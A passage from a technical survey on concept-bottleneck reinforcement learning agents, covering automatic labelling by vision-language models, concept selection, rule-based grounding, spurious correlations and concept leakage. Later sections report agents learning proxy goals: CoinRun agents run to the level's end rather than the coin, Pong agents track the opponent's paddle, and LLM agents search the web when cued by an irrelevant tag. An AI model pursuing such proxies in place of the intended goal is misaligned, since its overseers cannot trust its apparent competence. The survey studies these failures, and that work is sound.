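On DoorKey, the one-iteration version did surprisingly well, almost matching the full method, even though its labeled frames all came from an untrained agent, which rarely opens the door. The grid is small, so even a wandering agent must get through the door now and then, and the vote can pick those few frames out of thousands. In PixelCartPole, by contrast, an untrained agent soon drops the pole, so its frames presumably show little of what a long, steady run looks like.

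The 58% for DynamicObstacles is odd in another way, because the concept error is zero. The return had a standard deviation of 53 percentage points between runs, so some runs must have failed. Ye and colleagues measure concept error on the frames the agent visits. An agent that never leaves its corner sees only a few kinds of frame and can predict their concepts correctly. A low concept error therefore means little unless the return is also decent.

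### Correcting a concept while the agent runs

A person can correct a bottleneck agent by overwriting a wrong concept value. To test this, Ye and colleagues changed each discrete concept value with a probability of 0.2. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the concepts that helped most. The changes lowered the return considerably, and the return recovered as more concepts were restored. In two gridworld examples, correcting only "door open" fixed the agent's action.

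These corrections were always right, whereas a real supervisor first has to notice the error. The errors were also random. If f has adapted to mistakes that g makes regularly, as may have happened in Pong, correcting a wrong value could make the action worse.

### GPT-4o as the annotator

In the same 2024 study, Ye and colleagues replaced the human annotator with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI that takes images and text as input. With GPT-4o's labels, the agent earned 83% of the reference return in DoorKey and 88% in DynamicObstacles. It earned 22% in Boxing, 13% in Pong and 6% in PixelCartPole, the other three environments.

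GPT-4o's labels were poor even where the agent did well. In DoorKey, GPT-4o got about 30% of the concept values wrong. Its error rate for "door open" was 38%, compared with 50% for random guessing, even though the prompt explained that an open door may disappear from the picture. In PixelCartPole, it labeled the cart's position and the pole's angle well but not their velocities, which it had to estimate from several frames.

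More labels of this quality help only up to a point. As the DoorKey budget rose from 100 to 300 labels, the agent's concept error fell from 0.45 to 0.31, close to GPT-4o's error rate. A predictor can average out random labeling mistakes but will learn consistent ones. The agent's 83% return shows again that f can do fairly well with concepts that would mislead a person.

### Newer models as annotators

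GPT-4o is now an old model, and later studies have also used vision-language models to label images for agents. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) uses one to mark which statements about the task hold in each image, then trains a small classifier on its answers to avoid querying it at every step. The resulting agents completed tasks more often than agents trained with earlier reward methods based on vision-language models, in a gridworld, a robot manipulation task and a 3D object-collection task. These success rates don't show how accurate the labels were, because the method can work even when some labels are wrong.

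Parac and Ardon use the labels to track progress and compute rewards. Their policy has no concept bottleneck, but their way of handling wrong labels could be useful for one that does. They estimate how often the model labels each statement as true when it is true and when it is false, and combine this with known constraints. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a mistaken "drawer open" isn't enough by itself for the system to mark the task as finished. Estimating the error rates requires some correct labels, so a human annotator is still needed but has less work.

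*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic labelling on real camera images. GPT-5.1 labelled yes/no concepts such as "microwave door open" for a robot arm, with one query for every 50 frames. A decision tree, trained to imitate expert choices without reinforcement learning, then chose the robot's next skill from the predicted concepts. On average, the robot got through 95%, 85% and 95% of three tasks before its first wrong choice, but only 37% of a coffee-making task that depends on subtle visual details. These figures measure the robot's choices, so they are indirect evidence of how accurate the labels were. Replacing GPT-5.1's answers with similarity scores from CLIP, an older image-text model, made performance substantially worse on all four tasks.

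Letting the task shape the concepts carries a risk. In the same study, Wen and colleagues added a loss that rewards concept values for predicting the right skill. Giving it a large weight raised the coffee score from 44% to 80% in a version with deeper trees. But the score on a task with a cola can fell from 90% to 75%, and they suggest that the loss had distorted the concepts.

Motion may still be a weak point. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo et al., 2026) had models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 play 20 Atari games, and found that they often failed to infer which way objects were moving. GPT-4o also had trouble with motion concepts in PixelCartPole and Pong. But playing a game is harder than labelling its frames, and newer models have since come out, so the AtariBench result is only weak evidence of how well a current model would label frames.

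Human and automatic labelling can also be combined. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Concepts Worth Having*. They fitted a Gaussian process to a few human labels, using the internal features of a pretrained vision model. A Gaussian process predicts from similar labelled examples and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. With 340 annotated samples, the concept score on a set of rendered 3D shapes was 0.91, against at most 0.57 for methods that used only automatic labels. On bird photographs the scores were much closer, at 0.82 and 0.79. The automatic labels came from CLIP and a similar system, so a stronger annotator might narrow the gap.

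Debole and colleagues' method also requests fewer labels per frame, covering only the most uncertain concepts. LICORICE requests all twelve values for every frame it selects, even if only one is in doubt. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a second criterion in a model that predicts rewards, favouring labels for concepts that are both uncertain and influential on the predicted reward.

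### Which concepts are worth labelling?

Some concepts never affect what the agent should do, and labelling them is wasted effort. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) defines a concept as decision-relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that require different actions.

Their measure uses action values. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The distance between two states is the largest difference in value for any action:

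D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest distance between two states that the set can't tell apart.

In a small example from Raman and colleagues, an agent moves around a ring of four positions and earns 1 for each step that it begins at position 1 or 3. It can move left, move right or stay, and it must choose its action using only one concept. With "the position is even", it can stay on odd positions and move off even ones, which is optimal. This gives an average return of 9.5, which fits a discount factor of 0.9 and equally likely starting positions. With "the position is divisible by 3", positions 1, 2 and 4 look the same, so the agent must do the same thing in all three. Its best policy is to keep moving until it reaches position 3, so it leaves position 1, where staying would also earn 1 per step, and its average return is 9.1.

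If γ is the discount factor, V* the return of the best policy, and V_c the return of the best policy that sees only the chosen concepts, then for every state

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

When ε is 0, as it is for "even", the agent loses nothing by acting through the concepts. Otherwise the bound can be very loose. For "divisible by 3", staying is worth 10 at position 1 and 8.1 at position 2, so ε is 1.9 and the bound allows a loss of 380. The actual loss is never more than 0.9. The bound is a reason to prefer a small ε, but you can't use it to predict how well an agent will do.

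The selection algorithm, DRS, starts from an ordinary trained policy. It samples states from that policy's play, estimates their action values, and picks k concepts that minimize

Σ D(s, s′)(1 − Y(s, s′))

where Y is 1 if at least one chosen concept differs between the two states and 0 otherwise. In other words, it minimizes the total distance between states that remain indistinguishable. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the policy acts differently, or somewhat fewer if that is impossible. Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version finds the smallest possible ε. That version must separate pairs strictly in order of distance, which lowered performance in practice, so they dropped the requirement. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

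The DRS-log variant allows for imperfect concept predictors. If a concept's true value differs between two states and its predictor is right with probability δ, the two predictions differ with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². This probability is 0.905 for a 95% accurate predictor and 0.745 for an 85% accurate one. The variant therefore gives credit for separating the same pair of states with several concepts.

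Raman and colleagues compared DRS with random choice and two simple rules, using each method to choose a quarter of the available concepts. With perfect concept values, agents using DRS concepts earned more reward than the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a gridworld with the same twelve features as DoorKey, and 5% in Boxing. DRS did poorly in Pong. With learned predictors, DRS or DRS-log was best or close to it in all four environments tested. Good choices also made corrections more useful. After the researchers corrected a random half of the concepts in deliberately weakened agents, the agent with DRS concepts earned 87% more than the best alternative in the gridworld, but only 0.5% more in Boxing.

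In the gridworld, the twelve features became 44 yes/no concepts, such as "the agent faces right". DRS selected eleven, including three of the four directions, which the two simple rules left out. It also selected a concept for whether the door is open. GPT-4o often mislabeled direction and the door in DoorKey, so automatic labels may be least reliable for some of the concepts that matter most.

Selecting concepts with DRS reduces an annotator's work only modestly, since the eleven concepts still involve eight of the twelve features. The selection also requires the value of every candidate concept in the states DRS samples, and Raman and colleagues sampled 200,000 steps of play. A simulator provides those values automatically, but with a human annotator, choosing the concepts this way would take far more work than labelling all twelve features in LICORICE's 300 frames.

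## What can stand in for labels on individual states?

LICORICE needed the values of all twelve concepts in each of its 300 gridworld frames, whether a person or a machine supplied them. An engineer who knows something about the environment can often supply less information. It may be enough to specify which words exclude each other, what happens when the agent walks into a wall, or roughly what "left of" means. But training treats this knowledge as true, so a wrong rule can attach a word to the wrong thing in every frame, whereas a wrong label affects only one frame.

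### One latent variable per group of words

*Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration* (Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2018) is an early example of this trade from robotics. The researchers sorted a person's words into groups of mutually exclusive labels, such as "red" and "blue" for colour. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few latent variables and then reconstructs the image from them. Each group of words had its own linear classifier, which took only one latent variable as input, and no two classifiers shared a variable. The network also learned from unlabelled images, because it had to reconstruct them too.

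This design rules out the rotated encoder from the gridworld example, because a classifier that reads only u has high error until the encoder gives the door its own variable.

On drawings of coloured shapes, the full method's F1 scores were 0.88 for "blue" and 0.98 for "red", against 0.05 and 0.37 for an autoencoder trained without labels. The autoencoder is a weak baseline because nothing in its training determined which variable would hold colour, and Hristov and colleagues assigned it one. A classifier without reconstruction scored 0.76 and 0.78, and it was much worse at recognising that a colour had no label (0.29 against 0.87), but it beat the full method for "heart" and "square". In *Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration*, Hristov, Angelov and colleagues later worked with concepts from natural language instructions and turned demonstrations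 into symbolic plans that a robot could run.

*Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement* (Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020) cuts the labels to one word per demonstration. A person guided a robot arm through 100 presses on a table and described each with one of ten words, such as "soft" or "left". A soft press might also be slow, but the loss skips any group of words, such as those for speed, that has no label. When the team requested soft presses, 92% of the generated movements were soft, compared with 4% for the same model trained without labels. A different type of autoencoder reached 98% with or without labels, so labels were not always necessary for single words. But only the models trained with labels could reliably combine words, as in "hard, long and fast", because each group had its own variable.

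### Rules and a few answers per trajectory

Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWMs), which Andreoni and colleagues presented in October 2026, replace most of the labels with rules. Their Two Rooms environment is a 9×15 grid that resembles the running example, with a dividing wall, a door, and a goal in the far room. But the agent opens the door by stepping on a button, and stepping on lava ends the episode. The encoder outputs a truth value for each of six concepts (agent, goal, wall, lava, button and door) in each of the 135 cells, or 810 values per frame. It computes a cell's values from that cell's pixels alone.

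Nobody labels these 810 values. Each trajectory, meaning one recorded episode, comes with three yes-or-no answers: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. The rest of the information comes from rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". The rules are of three types:

- **Specification formulas** are true of some trajectories and false of others. "The agent eventually reaches the goal" is one, and its label is the yes-or-no answer.
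- **Constraints** hold in every trajectory, such as "there is always exactly one agent".
- **Transition rules** give the next state from the current state and the action. One of them opens the door after the agent has stood on the button.

Two Rooms takes 16 constraints and three transition rules, each written once for all cells and directions.

Gradient training requires truth values that vary continuously between 0 and 1. If A and B have truth values a and b, then "A and B" has the value ab, "not A" has 1 − a, and "A or B" has a + b − ab. "Eventually A" has the value 1 − Π(1 − a_t), where the product runs over all frames. If the encoder gives "the agent is on the goal" the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 in four frames, "eventually the agent is on the goal" has the value 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.71. When the label is yes, the gradient pushes up the last value more than twice as hard as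 each of the others, so training reinforces the frame that already looks most like success. When the label is no, all four values should be 0, so a "no" gives more definite information about each frame than a "yes".

The encoder learns by minimising four terms:

L = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λL_H

L_spec is the cross-entropy between the specification formulas and their labels, and it is the only term that uses labels. L_cons is the average of −log v over the constraints, where v is a constraint's truth value. L_pred compares the state the transition rules predict with the state the encoder infers from the next image. L_H discourages truth values near 0 or 1 early in training, to keep the encoder from settling on wrong values. Its weight λ starts at 1.5 and falls to zero by the middle of training.

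### One rule worked by hand

Take the constraint "if the agent moves right and stays put, there is a wall to its right". Let p and q be the truth values of "the agent is in this cell" before and after the move, and let w be the truth value of "there is a wall in the next cell". The action is known, so the "if" part has the value pq. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", which gives

v = 1 − pq(1 − w)

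Suppose the encoder already locates the agent fairly well but hasn't learned to recognise walls. It can reduce the loss in two ways:

| | p and q | w | v | −log v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Recognise the wall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Deny that the agent is there | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The loss is lower when the encoder denies that the agent is present, and an encoder that finds no agent in any cell satisfies every rule of this form without recognising any walls. This trivial solution violates the separate constraint that there is exactly one agent, but training can still get stuck near it. Andreoni and colleagues therefore block the gradient through the "if" part, so that p and q count as fixed evidence for this rule and only w can change. The encoder learns to find the agent from other parts of the loss.

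The block is essential, since without it the average F1 score in Two Rooms was at most 0.25, however many trajectories the encoder trained on. Without the entropy term L_H, the score was between 0.60 and 0.66. The choice of arithmetic also matters. A version that used the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" scored about 0.2, probably because a minimum or maximum passes the gradient to only one of its inputs.

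### Grounding and planning results

The full method reached an average F1 score of 1.00 in Two Rooms with 200 or more training trajectories, and 0.98 with 50. In Ice Slider, a puzzle in which the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge, it reached 1.00 with 50 trajectories and one answer for each. The 50 trajectories in Two Rooms have 150 answers in total, whereas LICORICE's 300 gridworld frames have 3,600 concept values. The environments differ, though, and someone had to write the rules. The trajectories were also unusually informative because they came from scripted policies that opened the door in about 62% of episodes and reached the goal in about 24%, rates that an untrained agent would be unlikely to match.

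Rules alone don't guarantee good grounding. NeSy-MM, an earlier neurosymbolic model that Andreoni and colleagues adapted as a baseline, received the same rules and labels but learned from sampled states in which every concept is definitely true or false. Its F1 score in Two Rooms was 0.78 even with 3,200 trajectories.

The other baseline, LeWorldModel, is a purely neural world model. A probe trained on true concept values recovered the concepts perfectly from its latent states for single images. After 40 imagined steps, the score for the two concepts that change, agent and door, fell to 0.86, or to 0.57 when the model was trained on only 50 trajectories. CGWM's scores stayed the same over 40 steps because it applies the exact transition rules and adds no new errors.

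To plan, CGWM encodes the first image and searches for a sequence of actions that makes "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible. LeWorldModel searches for actions with a high predicted reward and gets a new image every five actions. The table gives the share of test levels solved.

| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with button and door, no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
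| Two Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 actions | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no more actions than the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

CGWM also solved 96.3% of levels in Two Rooms with lava, and 88.4% with three times as much lava and no retraining. These results are strong, but CGWM received the exact dynamics of each environment, while LeWorldModel had to learn them. The comparison is especially uneven in the test with the moving door, because Andreoni and colleagues gave CGWM the new transition rules and LeWorldModel had no chance to learn them.

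### When the rules are wrong or incomplete

The method assumes that the rules are complete and exact, that the environment has no randomness, and that a single image shows the whole state. Few environments outside a simulator meet these assumptions, all of which Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge as limitations.

Even the rule about the wall, as stated above, is wrong for Two Rooms. An agent that walks into the closed door also stays put, so the rule would push the encoder to classify the door as a wall. Andreoni and colleagues make an exception for the door in the version they use for Two Rooms. The exception is easy to forget, and more trajectories would not correct the resulting mistake.

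Incomplete rules can produce a reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts satisfy every rule and label but have the wrong meaning. Suppose the only rule about the goal and the lava is that each ends the episode, and the only label is whether the episode ended early. An encoder that swapped the two concepts would fit the data perfectly. The separate labels for reaching the goal and stepping on lava prevent this swap. Anyone who writes rules for a new environment has to look for such symmetries, and labelling a few frames would catch the ones they miss with little effort.

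### A language model's definitions as a starting point

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025) requires less from the engineer. A language model writes a rough definition of each concept, and the agent refines it by playing. The concepts are relations between objects, and their useful meaning depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being "left of the ladder" matters only on the ladder's platform. In Seaquest, a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching the flags, so the concept should cover positions uphill of them.

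The language model's definition is a short piece of code. One for Kangaroo requires the player to be left of the ladder and at most 8 units above or below it. A small neural network then learns its own version, which takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and outputs a truth value. The agent acts on logical rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder on the same level", so reward can reshape what "left of" means. The loss is

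L = L_RL + (1 − γt/T) · c · L_CA

L_CA measures the disagreement between the network and the language model's code on a 49×49 grid of distances. The coefficient c weights this disagreement, t is the training step and T is the total number of steps. With γ = 1, the language model's influence fades to zero by the end of training.

In the first stage, Shindo and colleagues removed all enemies and rewarded only major achievements. They report average returns over three runs. Higher returns are better, including in Skiing, where the scores are negative.

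| Source of the concepts | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neural agent) | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |
| Expert's code | 3,683 | 983 | not reported |
| GPT-4o's code, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet's code, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
| GRAIL with Claude 4 Sonnet | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |

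GRAIL's clear success was in Kangaroo, where neither the language models' code nor reward alone worked well, but the combination nearly matched the expert. The definitions made little difference in the other two games, where learning from reward alone came within 3% of GRAIL with Claude and did better than GRAIL with GPT-4o. The GRAIL scores are also somewhat inflated because each is the best from several values of c.

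In the second stage, the team froze the concepts, brought the enemies back, and trained a neural policy to share control with the logical rules. They measured the agent's score and how often it achieved the intended goal, which is to reach the child at the top of the screen in Kangaroo and to rescue the divers in Seaquest.

| Agent | Kangaroo: points | Kangaroo: goals per episode | Seaquest: points | Seaquest: goals per episode |
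|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural agent | 2,589 | 0.65 | 2,216 | 0 |
| Expert's concepts | 5,925 | 3.48 | 4,706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 4,993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude 4 Sonnet | 8,155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

In Kangaroo, the agent with the most points reached the child less than a quarter as often as the agent with the expert's concepts. In Seaquest, only the two GRAIL agents completed any rescues, and they scored far fewer points than the others. GRAIL's Kangaroo agents reached the child less often than in the first stage, where they had reached it twice per episode using the same frozen concepts. This drop is weak evidence against the concepts, because the enemies make the game harder and the neural policy can collect points without pursuing the goal.

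Shindo and colleagues inspected heat maps of the concepts but did not measure concept error. Some concepts were wrong. In a few cases "left of ladder" was also high near a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform even for ladders lower down, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. These errors typically appeared when c was too low. But performance in Kangaroo improved as the concepts moved away from the language model's definitions, so a very high c would limit this improvement. Someone still has to check whether each departure from those definitions is a refinement or a mistake.

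GRAIL also starts with more than an image, since it reads object positions from the game's memory, and its list of concepts and its logical rules are fixed in advance. Newer language models may write better first definitions, but they would still have to guess details of the game that the agent can learn by playing.

### Concepts that still need names

*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also trains a concept layer, but with no labels, rules or definitions. It uses teams of agents, mostly in battles from the video game StarCraft II, where each agent sees only its own surroundings. Each agent compresses what it has seen and done into a fixed number of slots, which serve as its concepts, and uses them to estimate the value of each action. Training keeps the slots informative by requiring that each agent's observation can be reconstructed from its own slots, and the state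 of the whole game from all the agents' slots together. On one of the hardest maps, the team won more than 90% of its battles.

The slots have no names, so Sun and colleagues look for each slot's meaning after training. They measure how strongly each slot affects the reconstruction of each feature of the observation, such as an enemy's state. They then give every feature a slot of its own, choosing the assignment with the largest total effect. In one run, this matched the ninth slot to a particular enemy unit.

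This narrows down what a slot means but doesn't settle it. A slot that goes with an enemy could represent its health, its distance or something no one has a word for. Because each slot is a vector rather than a single truth value, it can also represent several of these at once. The matching step produces an answer even when the slots are thoroughly mixed. In the rotated gridworld encoder, u and v affect the reconstruction of the door and of the agent's position equally, but the procedure would still assign one of them to the door. Sun and colleagues' heat map is much cleaner, with distinct blocks for different allies and enemies. Checking whether a slot represents "enemy nearby" would still require frames in which the true answer is known. The same is true of causal variables that an agent learns without labels.

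## How do spurious correlations in raw observations lead to the wrong concept?

Even when an annotator labels every frame correctly, the word can become attached to the wrong feature if that feature matches the labels in nearly all the frames.

### The door and the room

In the gridworld, the agent can reach the right-hand room only through the open door. A competent agent walks through soon after opening the door and has no reason to shut it afterwards, so "door open" and "agent in the right-hand room" are usually both true or both false. Suppose they agree in 95% of the frames a competent policy visits. In the other 5%, the agent has opened the door but is still in the left-hand room.

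Suppose a detector for "door open" has actually learned to output "open" whenever the agent is in the right-hand room. Its accuracy on any set of frames equals the share of frames in which the two features agree. This is 95% on held-out frames from the same policy, but it falls to 50%, or chance, when the agent's position and the door's state are set at random. The errors on ordinary frames all occur while the agent stands on the near side of an open door, which is when a supervisor is most likely to check the readout.

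A small set of labels may not reveal the problem. The two features agree in 95% of frames, so 20 randomly chosen labeled frames have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no counterexample. When that happens, the room fits the labels as well as the door does. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 labels, and more if many of them come from the same episode.

One counterexample may not be enough either. If one example in twenty is a counterexample, the room detector still gets 19 labels right, and a large network can memorize the exception. The room may also be easier to learn than the door, since the picture always shows the agent but may not always show an open door.

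### Where the correlations come from

Sometimes two features are correlated because a third variable drives both. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, describe a self-driving car that trains where traffic is heavy by day and sparse at night. Brightness and traffic don't affect each other, but both follow the daily cycle of sun and human activity, which the car doesn't observe. If a special event fills the roads at night, the correlation no longer holds, and a policy that depends on it may fail.

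The way data is collected can also create a spurious correlation. In the earlier example, the model associates cows with mountains because someone chose Swiss photographs. In robotics, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) lists camera viewpoint, background and lighting as incidental factors that can correlate with successful actions in the training data. Filtering the data can strengthen such correlations. An engineer who keeps only successful gridworld episodes discards the most useful counterexamples, in which the agent opened the door and then wandered around the left-hand room.

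In the door example, the correlation comes from the policy. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) shows the same effect in a gridworld where the agent eats food to restore its health and collects keys to open chests. On two of the three maps, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats. The food signal is also noisy and sometimes shows food where there is none. A model learned from the agent's experience therefore tended to include holding a key as one cause of restored health. More episodes from the same policy would not correct this, because the agent would still rarely eat without a key.

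### Why a held-out test misses the error

Held-out frames from the same policy have the same 95% agreement as the training frames, so a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of that misleading figure. The agent's return can be just as uninformative. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers traditionally train and evaluate agents in identical environments, which masks any reliance on shortcuts.

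Scoring each combination separately exposes the room detector at once. The shares below are one way to get 95% agreement.

| Door | Agent's room | Share of frames | Room detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | Left | 45% | 100% |
| Open | Left | 5% | 0% |
| Open | Right | 50% | 100% |
| Shut | Right | 0% | No frames to test |

No amount of on-policy data can test the combination in the last row, because the policy never produces it. Someone has to construct those frames, for example by having the agent walk through the door and close it.

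Another test changes only the suspected cue. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, did this with language model agents that could search the web or run Python code. During training, they attached an irrelevant tag resembling a web-index label to factual questions but not to maths questions. They then tested the agent on maths questions with and without the tag. On one set of problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test of final answers alone would hardly have shown a problem.

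The agent developed the shortcut for search, which it had learned to use well. Comparable tags for Python had little effect, and the agent had made little progress on the maths questions that required Python. If this pattern is general, finding no shortcut in a half-trained agent is weak evidence that the same agent won't have one after more training. Yang and colleagues removed the shortcut by having another language model judge every tool call and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. This in effect labels every decision, which is practical only because a machine does the labelling.

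### Concept leakage

The room detector is wrong because its labels are consistent with two different features. A learned concept can also encode information beyond its intended meaning when its labels are correct and unambiguous. Both cases are concept leakage, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) divides into two types. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept carries more information about the task than its true value does. In interconcept leakage, it carries extra information about other concepts.

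Labels determine which side of a boundary an image should fall on, but a classifier usually outputs a probability that also depends on the image's distance from the boundary. This probability may therefore still vary with where the agent is standing, even among images correctly classified as "shut".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured this in an extreme case. They set the task of telling odd from even handwritten digits using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct label for both concepts was therefore always "no", so a predictor that used the true labels could only guess. They trained a concept network without the odd-or-even task, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from its output probabilities. The second network reached 69% accuracy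 instead of the expected 50%. The "is a 4" output followed the main direction of variation among the images, which by itself predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the model had to predict whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but had concepts for only two of them. A model given only the true values of those two concepts could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so it must have passed information about the third number through the two named concepts. An engineer who saw only the task score would think the two concepts were sufficient.

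An obvious defence is to pass on only a yes or a no, as LICORICE does for yes/no concepts. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, this rules out leakage by definition if the concepts are also trained separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about the images. The room detector is another reason for doubt, because its yes/no answer is entirely about the room. Rounding limits how much information gets through but doesn't ensure that the information is about the intended concept.

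Leakage is also easy to overlook because it doesn't directly hurt performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. One test is whether a model does better with its predicted concepts than the best possible predictor could with the true ones. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this surplus. In the digit experiment, the surplus is 19 percentage points.

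Low leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs by how much more each one's predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and one that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. The design with the lowest score, 0.002, predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts carry little extra information about the answer.

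*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi et al., 2026) adds a penalty on the total information that the concepts carry about the image. On one photo dataset, this raised a standard bottleneck's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0% with almost no change in concept accuracy. The paper also reports less leakage. But the penalty probably would not fix the door detector, since "agent in the right-hand room" takes no more information to store than "door open".

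### Pong without the ball

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that their agents mostly relied on something other than the ball's position, even though playing well would seem to require some concept of where the ball is.

Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects with properties such as position. Fixed functions turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and a small neural network learns to choose actions based on the relations. The team then converts the network into a readable decision tree. In the Pong tree, the choice of action depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and little on the ball.

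The shortcut works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 99.6% between the heights of the paddle and the ball. A linear probe for the ball's height could therefore reach an R² of about 0.99 from the paddle's height alone. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

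To confirm this, the team hid the opponent's paddle while leaving it in play. This makes the game no harder for a person who watches the ball, but agent scores fell from slightly above the human reference to about the level of random play. The same happened to ordinary deep agents trained on images. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect an agent's decision, had marked the ball and both paddles for those agents, so a reasonable person would have concluded that they were tracking the ball.

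Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by simply deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. The retrained agent scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play with the opponent hidden. Another fix, adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, also produced agents that didn't rely on the opponent.

Both repairs require a person to notice the problem and know which object is irrelevant. They also require a list of objects, which an image doesn't provide. Here the team took an almost perfect list from the game's memory. When they simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural versions of the agents still learned about as well in eight of nine games. In the gridworld, the policy needs the agent's position, so the engineer can't delete it altogether but can withhold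 it from the door detector. The rule-based world model CGWM does roughly this by evaluating each cell separately.

The same problem occurs in games other than Pong. Blüml and colleagues tested several types of agent on about 30 modified versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the game easier or left it about as hard, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. Every type of agent performed worse overall. SCoBots lost the least performance, about 20%, so object-based concepts reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

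### CoinRun and the coin at the end

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, but in the training levels, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward.

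The agents could still hit the coin by accident, so a success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy of always moving or jumping right. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

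Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, its estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. An engineer who saw the estimate rise toward the end of every training level might well have called it "near the coin".

The policy had learned a different proxy for the coin than the critic had, and nothing in training had pushed either to change. When the team made the end wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to standing at the wall. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. That gives some idea of which cues to suspect, but these two proxies would be hard to predict from it.

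### Adding rare combinations

The most direct remedy is to train on cases where the cue doesn't match the concept. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze where the agent looks for cheese, because the agent kept using location as a cue until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

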